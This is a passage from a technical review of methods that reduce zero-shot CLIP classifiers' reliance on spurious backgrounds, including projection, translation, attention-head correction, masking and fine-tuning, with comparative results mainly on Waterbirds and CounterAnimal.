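RoboShot, introduced by Adila, Shin and colleagues in *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models* (2023), uses a language model to identify misleading features, so the user doesn't need to know them. It prompts the model with "What are the biased/spurious differences between waterbirds and landbirds?" The answer might be "water background" and "land background". The difference between the two phrases' embeddings, rescaled to length 1, is a harmful direction $v$. A second prompt about the birds' true characteristics gives helpful directions $u$, such as the difference between the embeddings of "long beak" and "short beak".

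RoboShot projects the harmful directions out of the image embedding and then doubles its component along each helpful direction:

$$x\leftarrow x-\langle x,v\rangle v,\qquad x\leftarrow x+\langle x,u\rangle u$$

With ChatGPT as the language model, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 27.9% to 54.4% for a ViT-B/32, and average accuracy rose from 80.7% to 82.0%. For a ViT-L/14, worst-group accuracy rose from 27.3% to 45.2%, but average accuracy fell from 88.7% to 79.9%. For ALIGN, a similar model from Google, worst-group accuracy fell from 50.3% to 41.0% and average accuracy fell from 72.0% to 50.9%.

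For the ViT-B/32, removing the harmful directions alone achieved most of the gain, reaching 50.4% worst-group accuracy, while boosting the helpful ones alone reached only 30.2%. For the ViT-L/14, neither step had much effect alone (35.8% for removing and 29.8% for boosting).

RoboShot's results depend heavily on the language model. Three weaker language models brought the ViT-B/32's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to between 32.4% and 39.9%, still above the baseline. Adila and colleagues conclude that RoboShot with weaker models still beats the uncorrected classifier, but in their own results on PACS, a set of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, all three weaker models lowered worst-group accuracy, in one case from 82.1% to 71.9%.

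According to their theory, little of the harmful component remains on average when the estimated direction is nearly right. The proof assumes that errors in the direction are random and average zero. The estimate (0.6, 0.8) doesn't meet this assumption, because it leans consistently towards one of the classes.

### Moving the embedding by a fixed amount

Lu, Chai and Wang (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot Multimodal Models*, replaced projection with translation, which subtracts the same vector from every image that has a given background. Their method, TIE, embeds a prompt for each background $a$, such as "a photo with a water background", and rescales it to length 1 to get $v_a$. It then averages the component along $v_a$ over images with that background and subtracts that average:

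$$\lambda_a=\mathbb E[\langle x_a,v_a\rangle],\qquad x_a\leftarrow x_a-\lambda_a v_a$$

In the two-dimensional example, suppose the faulty direction is (0.6, 0.8) for water and its negative for land. If half the birds on water are waterbirds, their average component along this direction is about 0.70. After the translation, the waterbird on water scores 0.25 with "waterbird" and the landbird on water scores −0.55, so both predictions are correct. By symmetry, the predictions for the two birds on land are also correct. Translation works despite the error because it moves both birds by the same amount, preserving the difference between them. Projection removes more from the waterbird than from the landbird because the faulty direction points partly towards waterbirds.

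With a perfect direction, projection is better than translation because it removes all the variation in the background, not just the average. Lu and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their theoretical comparison. They also tried 36 combinations of synonyms for land and water and found TIE less sensitive to the wording than RoboShot.

The effect on the class scores is simple. For two class prompts $t_1$ and $t_2$,

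$$\langle x_a-\lambda_a v_a,\;t_1-t_2\rangle=\langle x_a,\;t_1-t_2\rangle-\lambda_a\langle v_a,\;t_1-t_2\rangle .$$

The last term is the same for every image with background $a$, so TIE applies a fixed correction for each background. Chuang and colleagues' similarities give plausible sizes for these corrections. If $\lambda_a$ is 0.25, TIE reduces the lead of "waterbird" on water by 0.25 × (0.70 − 0.66) = 0.01, and the lead of "landbird" on land by 0.25 × (0.75 − 0.65) = 0.025. At a temperature of 0.01, these corrections divide the odds of those labels by about 3 and 12.

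The correction depends on which images go into the average. In the Waterbirds training set, about 85% of the birds on water are waterbirds. With that share, the average component in the two-dimensional example rises to 0.91, and the waterbird on water scores only 0.05 with "waterbird". If the share were above about 94%, CLIP would misclassify it. On Waterbirds, Lu and colleagues found no significant difference between the average components of the two kinds of bird, and their estimated correction was close to the one that gave the best worst-group accuracy. The text direction therefore doesn't seem to lean strongly towards either bird for their prompts and images.

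A more serious limitation is that TIE needs a background label for every test image. A variant, TIE\*, uses CLIP to predict the background from the same prompts. When the prediction is wrong, TIE\* applies the correction for the other background and may make the error worse. Lu and colleagues found that predictions from a small network trained on 1,000 images with background labels were nearly good enough to match TIE.

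### Comparing an image with labelled examples

Density-Aware Translation, or DAT, from Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs*, doesn't move the embeddings, despite its name. It rescales the scores according to how typical an image is of each group. For each combination of class $y$ and background $a$, the method keeps a reference set of image embeddings and finds the $k$ members closest to the new image $x$. It then computes

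$$D_{y,a}(x)=\frac1k\sum_{o\in \mathrm{NN}_k(x)}\frac{d_k(x)}{d_k(o)},$$

where $\mathrm{NN}_k(x)$ is the set of those neighbours and $d_k$ is the distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour in the reference set. A value near 1 means that the image fits in with its neighbours, and a larger value means that it is an outlier. The affinity with a prompt naming both the class and the background, such as "a photo of a landbird in water", becomes

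$$\tilde s_{y,a}(x)=\frac{A(x,t_{y,a})}{(D_{y,a}(x)+\varepsilon)^{\lambda}},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. DAT also computes an average score for each class, and the class with the highest score of either kind wins.

DAT uses reference images because a landbird on water may have a high affinity with a "waterbird" prompt but still look unusual among photographs of waterbirds on water. On Waterbirds, Hasanebrahimi and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 10, which gives the reference images a lot of influence. With this setting, a half-percent difference in $D$ changes the score by 5%, whereas affinities of 0.28 and 0.29 differ by less than 4%. DAT is therefore closer to a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on a few labelled images than to the other methods here.

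The method uses 56 reference images per group, or 224 in all, labelled with both bird and background. For waterbirds on land, that is every example in the training set. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues call the method zero-shot because it doesn't update the model, even though it uses labelled images from the task. A simple classifier trained on the same 224 images would be a fairer comparison than prompts alone. Corrupting 15% of the group assignments hardly changed worst-group accuracy, so the labels needn't be perfect.

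### Results on the same test

Lu and colleagues tested several methods with the same class prompts, "a photo of a landbird" and "a photo of a waterbird". Hasanebrahimi and colleagues used the same prompts and report identical zero-shot results, so the table combines results from both papers. Each cell gives average accuracy on Waterbirds, then worst-group accuracy. DAT\* is a version of DAT that infers the backgrounds of its reference images.

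| Method | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 68.5% / 41.4% | 83.7% / 31.9% | 80.6% / 35.4% |
| Class prompts averaged over backgrounds | 79.2% / 60.3% | 87.7% / 64.2% | 79.5% / 39.1% |
| Bird-and-background prompts, centred embeddings | 78.8% / 58.9% | 83.0% / 66.5% | 78.2% / 58.4% |
| Calibrated text projection | 69.2% / 55.0% | 86.3% / 58.6% | 84.5% / 64.8% |
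| RoboShot | 71.9% / 54.4% | 64.4% / 45.2% | 69.1% / 26.6% |
| TIE\* | 76.9% / 61.2% | 79.0% / 61.6% | 81.2% / 34.1% |
| TIE | 79.8% / 71.4% | 84.1% / 78.8% | 83.6% / 53.0% |
| DAT\* (reference images) | 82.3% / 64.0% | 87.9% / 79.8% | 82.7% / 63.7% |
| DAT (reference images) | 80.4% / 75.1% | 89.6% / 83.3% | 83.8% / 75.1% |

(Hasanebrahimi and colleagues list RoboShot's worst-group accuracy on ResNet-50 as 69.6%. That doesn't fit the gap printed beside it and is probably a copying error, so the table uses Lu and colleagues' figure.)

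The methods with the best worst-group accuracy use extra labels. Without background labels, TIE\* does little better than averaging each class prompt over the two backgrounds, and on two of the three models it does worse. Another simple baseline (third row) uses four prompts that name both bird and background, and centres the embeddings by subtracting the average image embedding from the image embeddings, and likewise for text. For ViT-L/14, it beats every correction that uses neither background labels nor reference images.

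On CelebA the label makes less difference. With a ViT-L/14 and prompts for a celebrity with dark or blonde hair, worst-group accuracy was 73.4% without correction, 77.7% with calibrated text projection, 82.6% with RoboShot, 82.0% with TIE\* and 84.6% with TIE. DAT reached 84.9%. CLIP probably recognises gender in a portrait more reliably than the background behind a pasted bird, so TIE\* makes few wrong guesses.

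Gains were much smaller on FMoW, a set of satellite images in 62 classes where the non-core feature is which of five world regions an image comes from. TIE raised worst-region accuracy from 18.1% to 20.2%, while RoboShot lowered it to 10.9%. On photographs of skin lesions, where many benign cases include coloured patches, TIE raised a medical CLIP model's worst-group accuracy from 42.2% to 65.9%, but calibrated text projection, which works on Waterbirds, cut it to 21.4%.

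### Background words that bring animals with them

Most of these methods take their directions from text, on the assumption that the embedding of "water" represents only water. In their landscape experiment, Dai and Joshi found that "a photo of a camel" has a high affinity with empty deserts, and also that prompts for landscapes have a higher affinity with pictures of the animals that usually live there, even when the landscape isn't shown. If the embedding of "desert" partly represents camels, projecting it out will remove some of the evidence for camels, as projecting out the direction (0.6, 0.8) did for waterbirds.

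Dai and Joshi therefore tried taking the background direction from photographs. They embedded pictures of scenery, used the embeddings as the columns of a matrix $B$, and projected them out of each bird image's embedding with $I-B(B^\top B)^{-1}B^\top$. The table gives average and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with the usual two class prompts.

| Source of the background direction | CLIP ViT | CLIP ResNet |
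|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% / 35.7% | 92.9% / 36.1% |
| Text for land or a waterbody | 86.3% / 17.5% | 92.1% / 26.6% |
| Text for the specific scene, such as "a photo of lake" | 89.4% / 46.6% | 93.1% / 44.2% |
| A random photograph of any place | 90.6% / 42.7% | 90.7% / 48.3% |
| A random photograph of land or water, matching the image | 87.0% / 54.8% | 86.4% / 66.8% |
| The exact background | 87.6% / 55.5% | 87.7% / 75.2% |

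Removing the embeddings of the broad text prompts halved the ViT's worst-group accuracy, while removing the embedding of a photograph of the same type of scene raised it by 19 points. Using a photograph of a random place still added 7 points, so part of the gain is unrelated to land or water. CLIP's image embeddings share a large component, and removing any one of them removes some of that component, much as centring does.

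The failure of the text direction is hard to reconcile with TIE's success. Both tests used each image's known background to choose a text direction, which one applied by projection and the other by translation. Similarity to a single prompt usually varies little from image to image, so the two methods should have had similar effects. The wording may explain the difference, since TIE used "a photo with a water background" and Dai and Joshi used "a photo of waterbody". If so, text directions can work well, but a user without labelled test images cannot tell which wording will work.

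Wording also affected accuracy within Lu and colleagues' tests. For TIE\* on ViT-L/14, replacing "water" and "land" with the broader words "fluid" and "ground" lowered worst-group accuracy from 61.6% to 54.0%. Averaging over more specific words, such as "lake", "river" and "farmland", raised it to 65.3%.

Dai and Joshi got their best results when they also replaced the class prompts with a linear classifier trained on labelled Waterbirds embeddings. With the ViT, this classifier reached 72.3% accuracy in the worst group. Projecting out 20 random nature photographs raised this to 82.4%, without using the background label of any test image. Erasing the actual background from the pictures gave 91.1%. This is good evidence that information about the bird is largely separable from the background in the image embeddings, but a classifier trained on the task's labels is no longer zero-shot.

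### Correcting individual attention heads

A final embedding mixes everything the image encoder found. In 2023 Yossi Gandelsman and colleagues showed how to take it apart. Each layer of a Vision Transformer has several attention heads, which gather information from different patches of the image, followed by a small network called an MLP. Every layer adds its output to a running total, so the encoder's output is a sum:

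$$E(x)=z^0+\sum_{l}\sum_{h} z^{l,h}(x)+\sum_l m^l(x)$$

Here $z^0$ is the starting vector, $z^{l,h}$ is the output of head $h$ in layer $l$, and $m^l$ is the output of that layer's MLP. An inner product of a sum is a sum of inner products, so each head makes its own contribution to the difference between two class scores:

$$c^{l,h}(x)=\langle P z^{l,h}(x),\;g(t_1)-g(t_2)\rangle$$

The matrix $P$ maps the encoder's output into the space shared with text. Gandelsman and colleagues matched each attention head to short descriptions of what it responds to, so a person can read them and remove heads that seem to encode scenery. This takes a lot of work, and the descriptions can be inconclusive.

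Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025) automated the choice of heads in *Debiasing CLIP* with a method called Locate-Then-Correct. It needs labelled images in which bird and background conflict, and they had 240. For each image, the method finds the head with the largest contribution. Heads that rank first more often when CLIP is wrong than when it is right probably carry the misleading signal, and heads with the opposite pattern probably carry the bird. Of the 384 heads in the ViT-L/14, the method selected one background-related head and two bird heads.

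The correction replaces each background-related head's output with its average over the dataset, so that the output no longer varies with the image. It then strengthens the bird heads the same way RoboShot strengthens the whole embedding, using GPT-4o's list of visual differences between the classes. The table gives average and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
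|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 72.1% / 49.7% | 72.3% / 44.5% | 69.5% / 50.3% |
| Heads chosen by reading descriptions | 76.7% / 62.3% | 78.5% / 61.8% | 71.5% / 58.7% |
| Calibrated text projection | 73.3% / 68.1% | 78.6% / 73.3% | 41.9% / 18.1% |
| RoboShot | 63.0% / 57.5% | 79.0% / 70.5% | 71.6% / 60.7% |
| Locate-Then-Correct | 74.6% / 73.3% | 84.1% / 74.6% | 74.9% / 71.3% |

Most of the improvement came from strengthening the bird features. For ViT-L/14, neutralising the background-related head alone raised worst-group accuracy from 44.5% to 51.8%, while strengthening the bird features in the bird heads alone raised it to 72.9%. Strengthening the same features in the whole embedding reached only 45.2%, so targeting those heads was essential. Applying both steps to random heads lowered worst-group accuracy to 15.2%.

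Yeo and colleagues also found that CLIP's background-related head for Waterbirds seems to encode the association between background and bird more than the background itself. Removing it reduced CLIP's ability to name the background much less than removing another head did. If this holds more widely, a correction could weaken a misleading association and still let the model recognise water.

These figures shouldn't be compared directly with the earlier ones. Without any correction, worst-group accuracy for a ViT-L/14 was 27.3% in Adila and colleagues' tests, 31.9% in Lu and colleagues', 44.5% in Yeo and colleagues' and 45.3% in Chuang and colleagues'. With RoboShot, it was 45.2% in the method's own paper but 70.5% in Yeo and colleagues' tests, a bigger difference than many of the gains these papers report. The papers differ in ways that could matter. For example, Adila and colleagues' main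 results use every image in the dataset, not just the test set.

All the Waterbirds comparisons also use the problematic class names "landbird" and "waterbird", which may account for part of the gain. For a harder test, Yeo and colleagues turned to CounterAnimal's real photographs. They reused the background heads they had found on Waterbirds and measured accuracy on the photographs with hard backgrounds.

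| Accuracy on hard photographs | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 54.8% | 66.1% | 72.7% |
| Calibrated text projection | 52.9% | 60.0% | 70.4% |
| RoboShot | 53.5% | 65.8% | 72.1% |
| Locate-Then-Correct | 55.2% | 66.3% | 73.8% |

The best method gained at most 1.1 points, and the two projection methods lowered accuracy on every model. One reason may be that CounterAnimal has many kinds of background, so no single direction separates the helpful ones from the misleading ones. Another may be that the heads came from a different task. If the heatmap study is right that most errors on CounterAnimal are confusions between similar animals, removing the background could correct only a few of them.

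### What the user has to know

The methods differ in how much the user must know about the misleading feature. The table lists what each method needs besides the class names.

| Method | Does the user have to name the feature? | Images needed in advance, and labels |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated text projection | Yes | None |
| RoboShot | No, a language model proposes it | None |
| TIE | Yes | Images from the task, and the background label of every test image |
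| TIE\* | Yes | Unlabelled images from the task |
| DAT | Yes | Reference images labelled with class and background |
| DAT\* | Yes | Reference images labelled with class |
| Projection with background photographs | No, but the user has to choose suitable photographs | Photographs of scenery |
| Locate-Then-Correct | Through the labels | Images labelled with class and background |

RoboShot requires the least input from the user, but it fails if the language model doesn't identify the feature. On a dataset of men and women in various occupations, it did little to reduce CLIP's gender bias and sometimes increased it. Yeo and colleagues suspect that the language model's safeguards kept it from naming gender as a source of bias.

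Naming the wrong feature has a similar result. Lu and colleagues describe a bird photograph in which a watermark dominated CLIP's heatmap. When they applied TIE with a prompt for a water background, the attention stayed on the watermark. It moved to the bird when they used "a photo with a watermark", but choosing that prompt required noticing the watermark first.

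## Does masking out the background solve the problem?

Masking removes the background without requiring the user to name the misleading feature. If the classifier receives only the part of a photograph that shows a bird, it shouldn't matter whether the rest showed water, a forest or a watermark. But the bird is difficult to locate, and the experiments with the most impressive results used the correct answer to locate it.

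### OCCAM step by step

OCCAM (Object-Centric Classification with Applied Masks), a procedure from 2025, needs no training and has four steps:

1. A segmentation model divides the photograph into regions without naming them. OCCAM discards masks that are tiny, badly fragmented or spread around the edges of the picture, as a background usually is.
2. Each remaining region becomes a separate picture. OCCAM paints everything outside the mask grey, crops a square around the region and enlarges it. Alternatively, it passes the whole photograph and the mask to Alpha-CLIP, a modified CLIP with an extra input for masks.
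3. A selection rule picks the region that is most likely to be the labelled object.
4. CLIP classifies that region with ordinary text prompts.

The developers compared two main selection rules. One picks the region to which CLIP gives the highest probability of the true class, so it works only when the answer is already known. The other needs no label. It runs $M=5$ CLIP models on each region $r$ and picks the region with the lowest average entropy:

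$$\bar H(r)=-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_y p_m(y\mid r)\ln p_m(y\mid r)$$

Entropy is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one class, so this rule favours regions that the models classify confidently.

The tests included Waterbirds, CounterAnimal and three other datasets. UrbanCars images show city or country cars pasted onto urban or rural scenes, along with a second object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The ImageNet-9 test puts objects from nine broad categories on backgrounds from other categories. ImageNet-D contains generated pictures of objects in odd places, such as plates in a swimming pool. The prompts name bird species for Waterbirds and car models for UrbanCars, and the method then groups these into each dataset's two classes.

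The table gives results for grey backgrounds with the better of two segmentation models. The first two rows show worst-group accuracy, the next two show accuracy, and the last shows the accuracy gap between easy and hard photographs.

| Test | ViT-L/14, no mask | ViT-L/14, region chosen without label | ViT-L/14, region chosen with true label | ResNet-50, no mask | ResNet-50, region chosen with true label |
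|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 83.6% | 86.8% | 96.0% | 72.9% | 92.5% |
| UrbanCars | 87.2% | 95.2% | 100.0% | 64.8% | 100.0% |
| ImageNet-9 | 91.9% | 88.6% | 95.2% | 81.1% | 85.6% |
| ImageNet-D | 17.6% | 60.4% | 68.0% | not reported | not reported |
| CounterAnimal gap | 15.0 points | 8.8 points | 8.5 points | not reported | not reported |

With SigLIP in place of CLIP, masking raised accuracy on ImageNet-D from 59.4% to 78.5%. The best multimodal language model in the comparison, LLaVA 1.5, scored 73.3%. However, the comparison favors SigLIP, because the true label was used to choose its image region and LLaVA had no such help.

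### How much depends on knowing the answer

The results with true labels show what CLIP could do if something else always picked the right object, so a user couldn't expect the same accuracy on new photographs. Without the label, masking keeps 85% of its gain on ImageNet-D and about 60% on UrbanCars, but only a quarter on Waterbirds. On ImageNet-9, it does worse than not masking at all.

Using the correct label to choose a region can also inflate accuracy, because the chosen region may be background that happens to favour the right class. If a picture has five uninformative regions and each favours one of two classes at random, at least one will favour the correct class 97% of the time.

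On Waterbirds, this seems to have had little effect. The developers checked 100 images, and the true-label rule picked something other than the bird in only 5. Hand-made bird masks gave a slightly higher worst-group accuracy of 96.7%. They report no such check for UrbanCars, which also has two classes, so its perfect score is more suspect.

The two rules score almost equally on a standard measure. For ImageNet photographs, the true-label rule ranked a random object region above a random non-object region 90.1% of the time, compared with 89.6% for the entropy rule. But a classifier has to find the best region in each photograph. If nine other regions each had an independent 10% chance of outranking the object, at least one would do so in 61% of photographs. When the true-label rule makes such a mistake, the region it picks still tends to support the right answer, but the entropy rule has no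 safeguard against picking a region that supports a wrong one.

Choosing the region by confidence alone, meaning the one with the highest probability for any class, lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 78.6%, from 83.6% without masks.

### Grey paint or a mask channel

Painting the background grey removes the context and produces an unusual picture. Sun, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Alpha-CLIP*, tried to avoid both problems by telling CLIP where to look without changing the photograph. A Vision Transformer starts by turning each patch of pixels $x_p$ into a vector. Alpha-CLIP adds a term for the mask $\alpha_p$, which is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere:

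$$e_p=W_{\text{RGB}}\,x_p+W_\alpha\,\alpha_p$$

The weights $W_\alpha$ start at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly like CLIP. Sun and colleagues then trained the image encoder on millions of masked regions with matching descriptions and left the text encoder unchanged. For a tenth of the training samples, they used a whole image with its original caption and a mask covering the entire image, so that the model could still recognise full scenes.

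Alpha-CLIP, given ground-truth object masks, raised ViT-L/14's accuracy on 919 ImageNet classes from 73.5% with ordinary CLIP to 77.4%. Its accuracy was 75.6% with a rectangular box around the object and 73.4% with a mask covering the whole image. An earlier model fine-tuned on images with blanked backgrounds reached only 63.5%, though it was designed for segmentation. MaskCLIP, which needs no extra training, reached 77.0%.

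In Alpha-CLIP, the background pixels still enter the encoder through $W_{\text{RGB}}$, so they can influence the score, and OCCAM's results suggest that they do. The next table shows ViT-L/14 results with the same segmentation model. The brackets show the change from each model's accuracy without a mask. As before, the first two rows are worst-group accuracies.

| Test | Grey, true label | Mask channel, true label | Grey, no label | Mask channel, no label |
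|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 96.0% (+12.4) | 89.1% (+9.3) | 86.8% (+3.2) | 84.7% (+4.9) |
| UrbanCars | 100.0% (+12.8) | 97.6% (+10.4) | 95.2% (+8.0) | 91.2% (+4.0) |
| ImageNet-9 | 95.2% (+3.3) | 93.1% (+2.9) | 88.6% (−3.3) | 91.2% (+1.0) |
| ImageNet-D | 68.0% (+50.4) | 53.9% (+30.4) | 60.4% (+42.8) | 44.7% (+21.2) |

Greying out the background works better whenever the true label is used to choose the mask. Without the label, the mask channel does better on ImageNet-9, probably because it leaves the real object visible when the mask is wrong, whereas greying out removes it.

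A newer method, *LAS-CLIP* (Dinh-Duc, Dinh and colleagues, 2026), leaves CLIP's weights unchanged. It adds a small module, with at most 145,000 trainable parameters, that uses the mask to adjust how strongly patches attend to one another in the encoder's last three layers. Dinh-Duc and colleagues trained it on 100,000 examples. They report accuracy similar to or better than Alpha-CLIP's, and a qualitative comparison in which their method handled incorrect masks better. Without a mask, the model is the original CLIP.

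### What remains after the background is gone

On CounterAnimal, masking the background with grey cut ViT-L/14's accuracy gap between easy and hard photographs from 15.0 to 8.5 points. If backgrounds caused the whole gap, masking should have eliminated it. OCCAM's developers conclude that the hard photographs are about 8 to 10 points harder for reasons other than their backgrounds. For two stronger models, masking hardly changed the gap, which was about 10 points for the model trained on DataComp and 6 points for the one trained on DFN-5B.

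Even so, the 6.5-point fall is over 40% of the original gap, whereas Agarwal and colleagues, using heatmaps, attributed only about a tenth of the gap to backgrounds in a smaller CLIP model. Masking can also reveal cases where CLIP would have been wrong without a familiar background, which those heatmaps miss. But OCCAM also enlarges the animal, which could help more with the hard photographs.

*Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2025) reports that cropping alone has an effect. For a ConvNeXt trained on ImageNet labels, the CounterAnimal gap was 15.6 points on full images and 11.5 points on images cropped to a detected object. An ordinary centre crop, which ignores where the animal is, already reduced the gap to 13.0 points. A centre crop also removes some background, so this result doesn't separate the effect of cropping from the effect of removing background,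 but it shows that OCCAM's 6.5 points are not a clean measure of background influence.

Masking can't fix bad class names either. In *SegDebias*, Wu and Cai (2025) located the birds in Waterbirds with a detector and the Segment Anything model, using the prompt "Photo of a bird". This prompt is fair because the user knows that every picture shows a bird. They then replaced the background in several ways and classified the images with a ViT-L/14, using "waterbird" and "landbird" prompts.

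| Background | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.4% | 45.3% |
| Masked out | 88.9% | 56.5% |
| Filled with random noise | 60.2% | 33.9% |
| Bird repainted onto a random noisy background | 86.2% | 64.3% |
| Adjusted until neither class is favoured | 88.2% | 71.6% |

Masking out the background still left worst-group accuracy at only 56.5%. OCCAM's ViT-L/14 reached 83.6% with species names and no masking, so better names appear to help much more than removing the background.

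What replaces the background matters too, because a blank or noisy area can itself be closer to one prompt than to the other. To correct for this, Wu and Cai altered the background pixels until the affinities with the two prompts differed by less than 0.001. At a temperature of 0.01, a difference that small changes the odds by at most about 10%. The method also raised worst-group accuracy for two smaller models, but lowered their average accuracy by 5 and 8 points.

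### Finding the object isn't the same as identifying it

*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) trains classifiers on images with swapped backgrounds and compares them with three zero-shot baselines. The first uses SAM 3, a successor to Segment Anything that can look for an object by name, as the classifier. It prompts SAM 3 with each class name and chooses the class whose mask covers the largest area. The second is a CLIP ViT-bigG trained on LAION-2B, with no masking. The third is Qwen3-VL, a multimodal language model, instructed to ignore the background.

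The experiments used two datasets, Waterbirds and Spawrious. Spawrious contains generated pictures of four dog breeds against six backgrounds. It has six test settings, so the table gives the range of results across them.

| Model | Waterbirds, average / worst group | Spawrious, average | Spawrious, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 3, largest mask | 64.1% / 38.0% | 77.2–81.6% | 51.2–64.0% |
| CLIP ViT-bigG | 60.0% / 31.5% | 91.9–97.0% | 79.6–92.4% |
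| Qwen3-VL, told to ignore the background | 86.5% / 70.6% | 86.8–93.0% | 72.8–85.7% |

SAM 3 does badly on both datasets. One likely reason is that it can outline the same bird for "landbird" and "waterbird", and the size of an outline is weak evidence of which name fits better.

Roder and Schweighofer found that Qwen3-VL did much better than the other two on Waterbirds, but that its performance dropped significantly without the instruction. On Spawrious, plain CLIP beat Qwen3-VL in every setting. They suggest that dogs are common in web data and that these breeds have no strong link to particular backgrounds. Masking the background helps little when CLIP has learned no misleading association with it.

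### The costs of masking

Every masking method depends on its segmentation. OCCAM's weaker segmentation model always split a photograph into five regions. With this model, the ResNet-50 scored 80.6% on ImageNet-9, slightly below its 81.1% without masks, even though the region was chosen using the true label. Segmentation models can also miss very small objects. SAM 3 missed the dog in fewer than 0.1% of Spawrious pictures, generally because the dog was tiny and hard to make out.

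A perfect mask can still remove useful evidence when the object is small or blurred, because enlarging the object adds no detail to make up for the lost context. Janouskova and colleagues measured the loss by giving SigLIP 2 either the full image or a crop around an object that a detector had found without the label. They also combined the two. The detector gives each crop $k$ a score $w_k$ for how much it looks like an object, and the classifier gives its top prediction a probability $p_k$. The method selects the crop with the highest $w_kp_k$ and uses its prediction only if

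$$w_k\,p_k>w_1\,p_{\text{full}},$$

where $w_1$ is the highest object score in the image and $p_{\text{full}}$ is the classifier's confidence on the full image. Otherwise, the prediction for the full image stands.

| Test | Full image | Crop only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.1% | 77.2% | 82.4% |
| Hard ImageNet | 74.4% | 57.3% | 73.1% |
| CounterAnimal, easy | 92.0% | 91.0% | 92.6% |
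| CounterAnimal, hard | 82.4% | 83.0% | 84.3% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that fooled earlier classifiers) | 60.9% | 64.6% | 65.9% |
| ObjectNet | 60.7% | 59.4% | 64.0% |

Using only the crop lowers accuracy by 5 points on ordinary ImageNet photographs and by 17 on Hard ImageNet, where objects tend to be small and in typical settings. Part of that loss occurs because the crop sometimes contains the wrong object. When Janouskova and colleagues used the true label to find the object, the combined method was more accurate than using the full image on Hard ImageNet too. For fungi, whose surroundings help to identify the species, cropping cut the accuracy of BioCLIP, a CLIP model for biology, from 18.6% to 13.6%.

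The combined method avoids most of these losses and gains about 2 points on the hard CounterAnimal photographs. It also raises the accuracy of a CLIP ViT-B/32 from 59.8% to 62.3% on ImageNet and from 27.0% to 36.6% on ImageNet-A. Janouskova and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement probably comes from averaging out mistakes over several views of the image. Still, keeping the full image as a fallback looks safer than always masking when a user doesn't know whether the backgrounds will help or mislead.

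These masking methods take extra computation. For a photograph with ten candidate regions, OCCAM's entropy rule needs 50 passes through an image encoder, compared with one for ordinary CLIP, and the segmentation model has to run first. Wu and Cai's background adjustment takes an average of just under 70 milliseconds per image on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor, in addition to detection and segmentation. The extra computation is repeated for every new photograph, so Roder and Schweighofer chose to use masks during training instead.

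## Can fine-tuning make the score rely on core features?

Fine-tuning continues CLIP's training on labelled images from the task. Unlike masking, it adds most of its extra computation during training. The fine-tuned model has seen labelled examples of the classes, so its predictions are no longer strictly zero-shot, and the fair comparison is with other fine-tuned models.

Ordinary fine-tuning can make a model depend more on backgrounds. It minimises the average loss on the training images, so it rewards any feature that predicts the label there. Most task datasets are also far smaller and less varied than CLIP's web data. *RAVL* (Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a collection in which butterflies mostly appear with flowers. A model fine-tuned on it may associate flowers with the word "butterfly", then miss butterflies without flowers and mislabel other animals among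 flowers.

The same thing can happen with a training set as large as ImageNet. In *StarFT*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a CLIP model on ImageNet and tested it on Waterbirds before and after. Accuracy fell by 4.9 points for landbirds on water and by 4.4 points for waterbirds on land, but rose slightly for birds on their usual backgrounds. They used FLYP ("fine-tune like you pre-train"), a 2023 method that keeps CLIP's contrastive loss and updates both encoders. FLYP usually produces a more robust model than training the image encoder with a new classification layer.

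Zaazou and Thomas measured how far a change of background moves the embeddings. They took the distance between the average embedding of birds on land and that of the same birds on water, and divided it by the normal spread of the embeddings. Fine-tuning on images where every bird had its usual background raised this index from 30.4 to 38.5 for CLIP and from 36.8 to 45.1 for SigLIP 2.

Fine-tuning changes much more than the response to backgrounds. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) used a similarity measure that equals 1 when two models arrange images in the same way. After ordinary fine-tuning, the similarity to the original CLIP was 0.40. In a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model, only 19% of the original components were still active. Some of the others may have moved rather than disappeared,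 since the autoencoder could no longer reconstruct the new embeddings properly.

A simple penalty on changes to the image embeddings kept the similarity at 1.00 and preserved 67% of the components. Morelli and colleagues report that generic penalties like this already recover most of the lost robustness. A method aimed at core features therefore has to do better than keeping the model close to the original.

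*RAVL* was an early attempt to target the misleading features directly. It divides images into regions, groups similar regions, and looks for groups that coincide with classification errors. It then fine-tunes the model to match class names with the other regions and to separate them from the misleading ones. In tests on everyday photographs where the search had worked well, worst-group accuracy was 31.0% with standard fine-tuning and 40.8% with *RAVL*. Upsampling, a much simpler method that repeats some training examples more often, achieved most of that gain, reaching 37.7%.

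### Average risk and worst-case risk

Keeping a model close to the original CLIP preserves CLIP's misleading associations along with its useful ones. Li and colleagues designed dual risk minimization (DRM) to preserve the core features specifically. The risk $R_d(\theta)$ of a classifier with parameters $\theta$ is its average loss in a domain $d$, such as photographs from one set of cameras. The loss on one photograph is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the correct label.

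Ordinary fine-tuning minimises the risk $R_s$ in the training domain. Worst-case training minimises the highest risk in any domain the classifier might meet. DRM aims for the lowest training risk that keeps the worst case below some limit $\alpha$:

$$\min_\theta R_s(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_d R_d(\theta)\le\alpha$$

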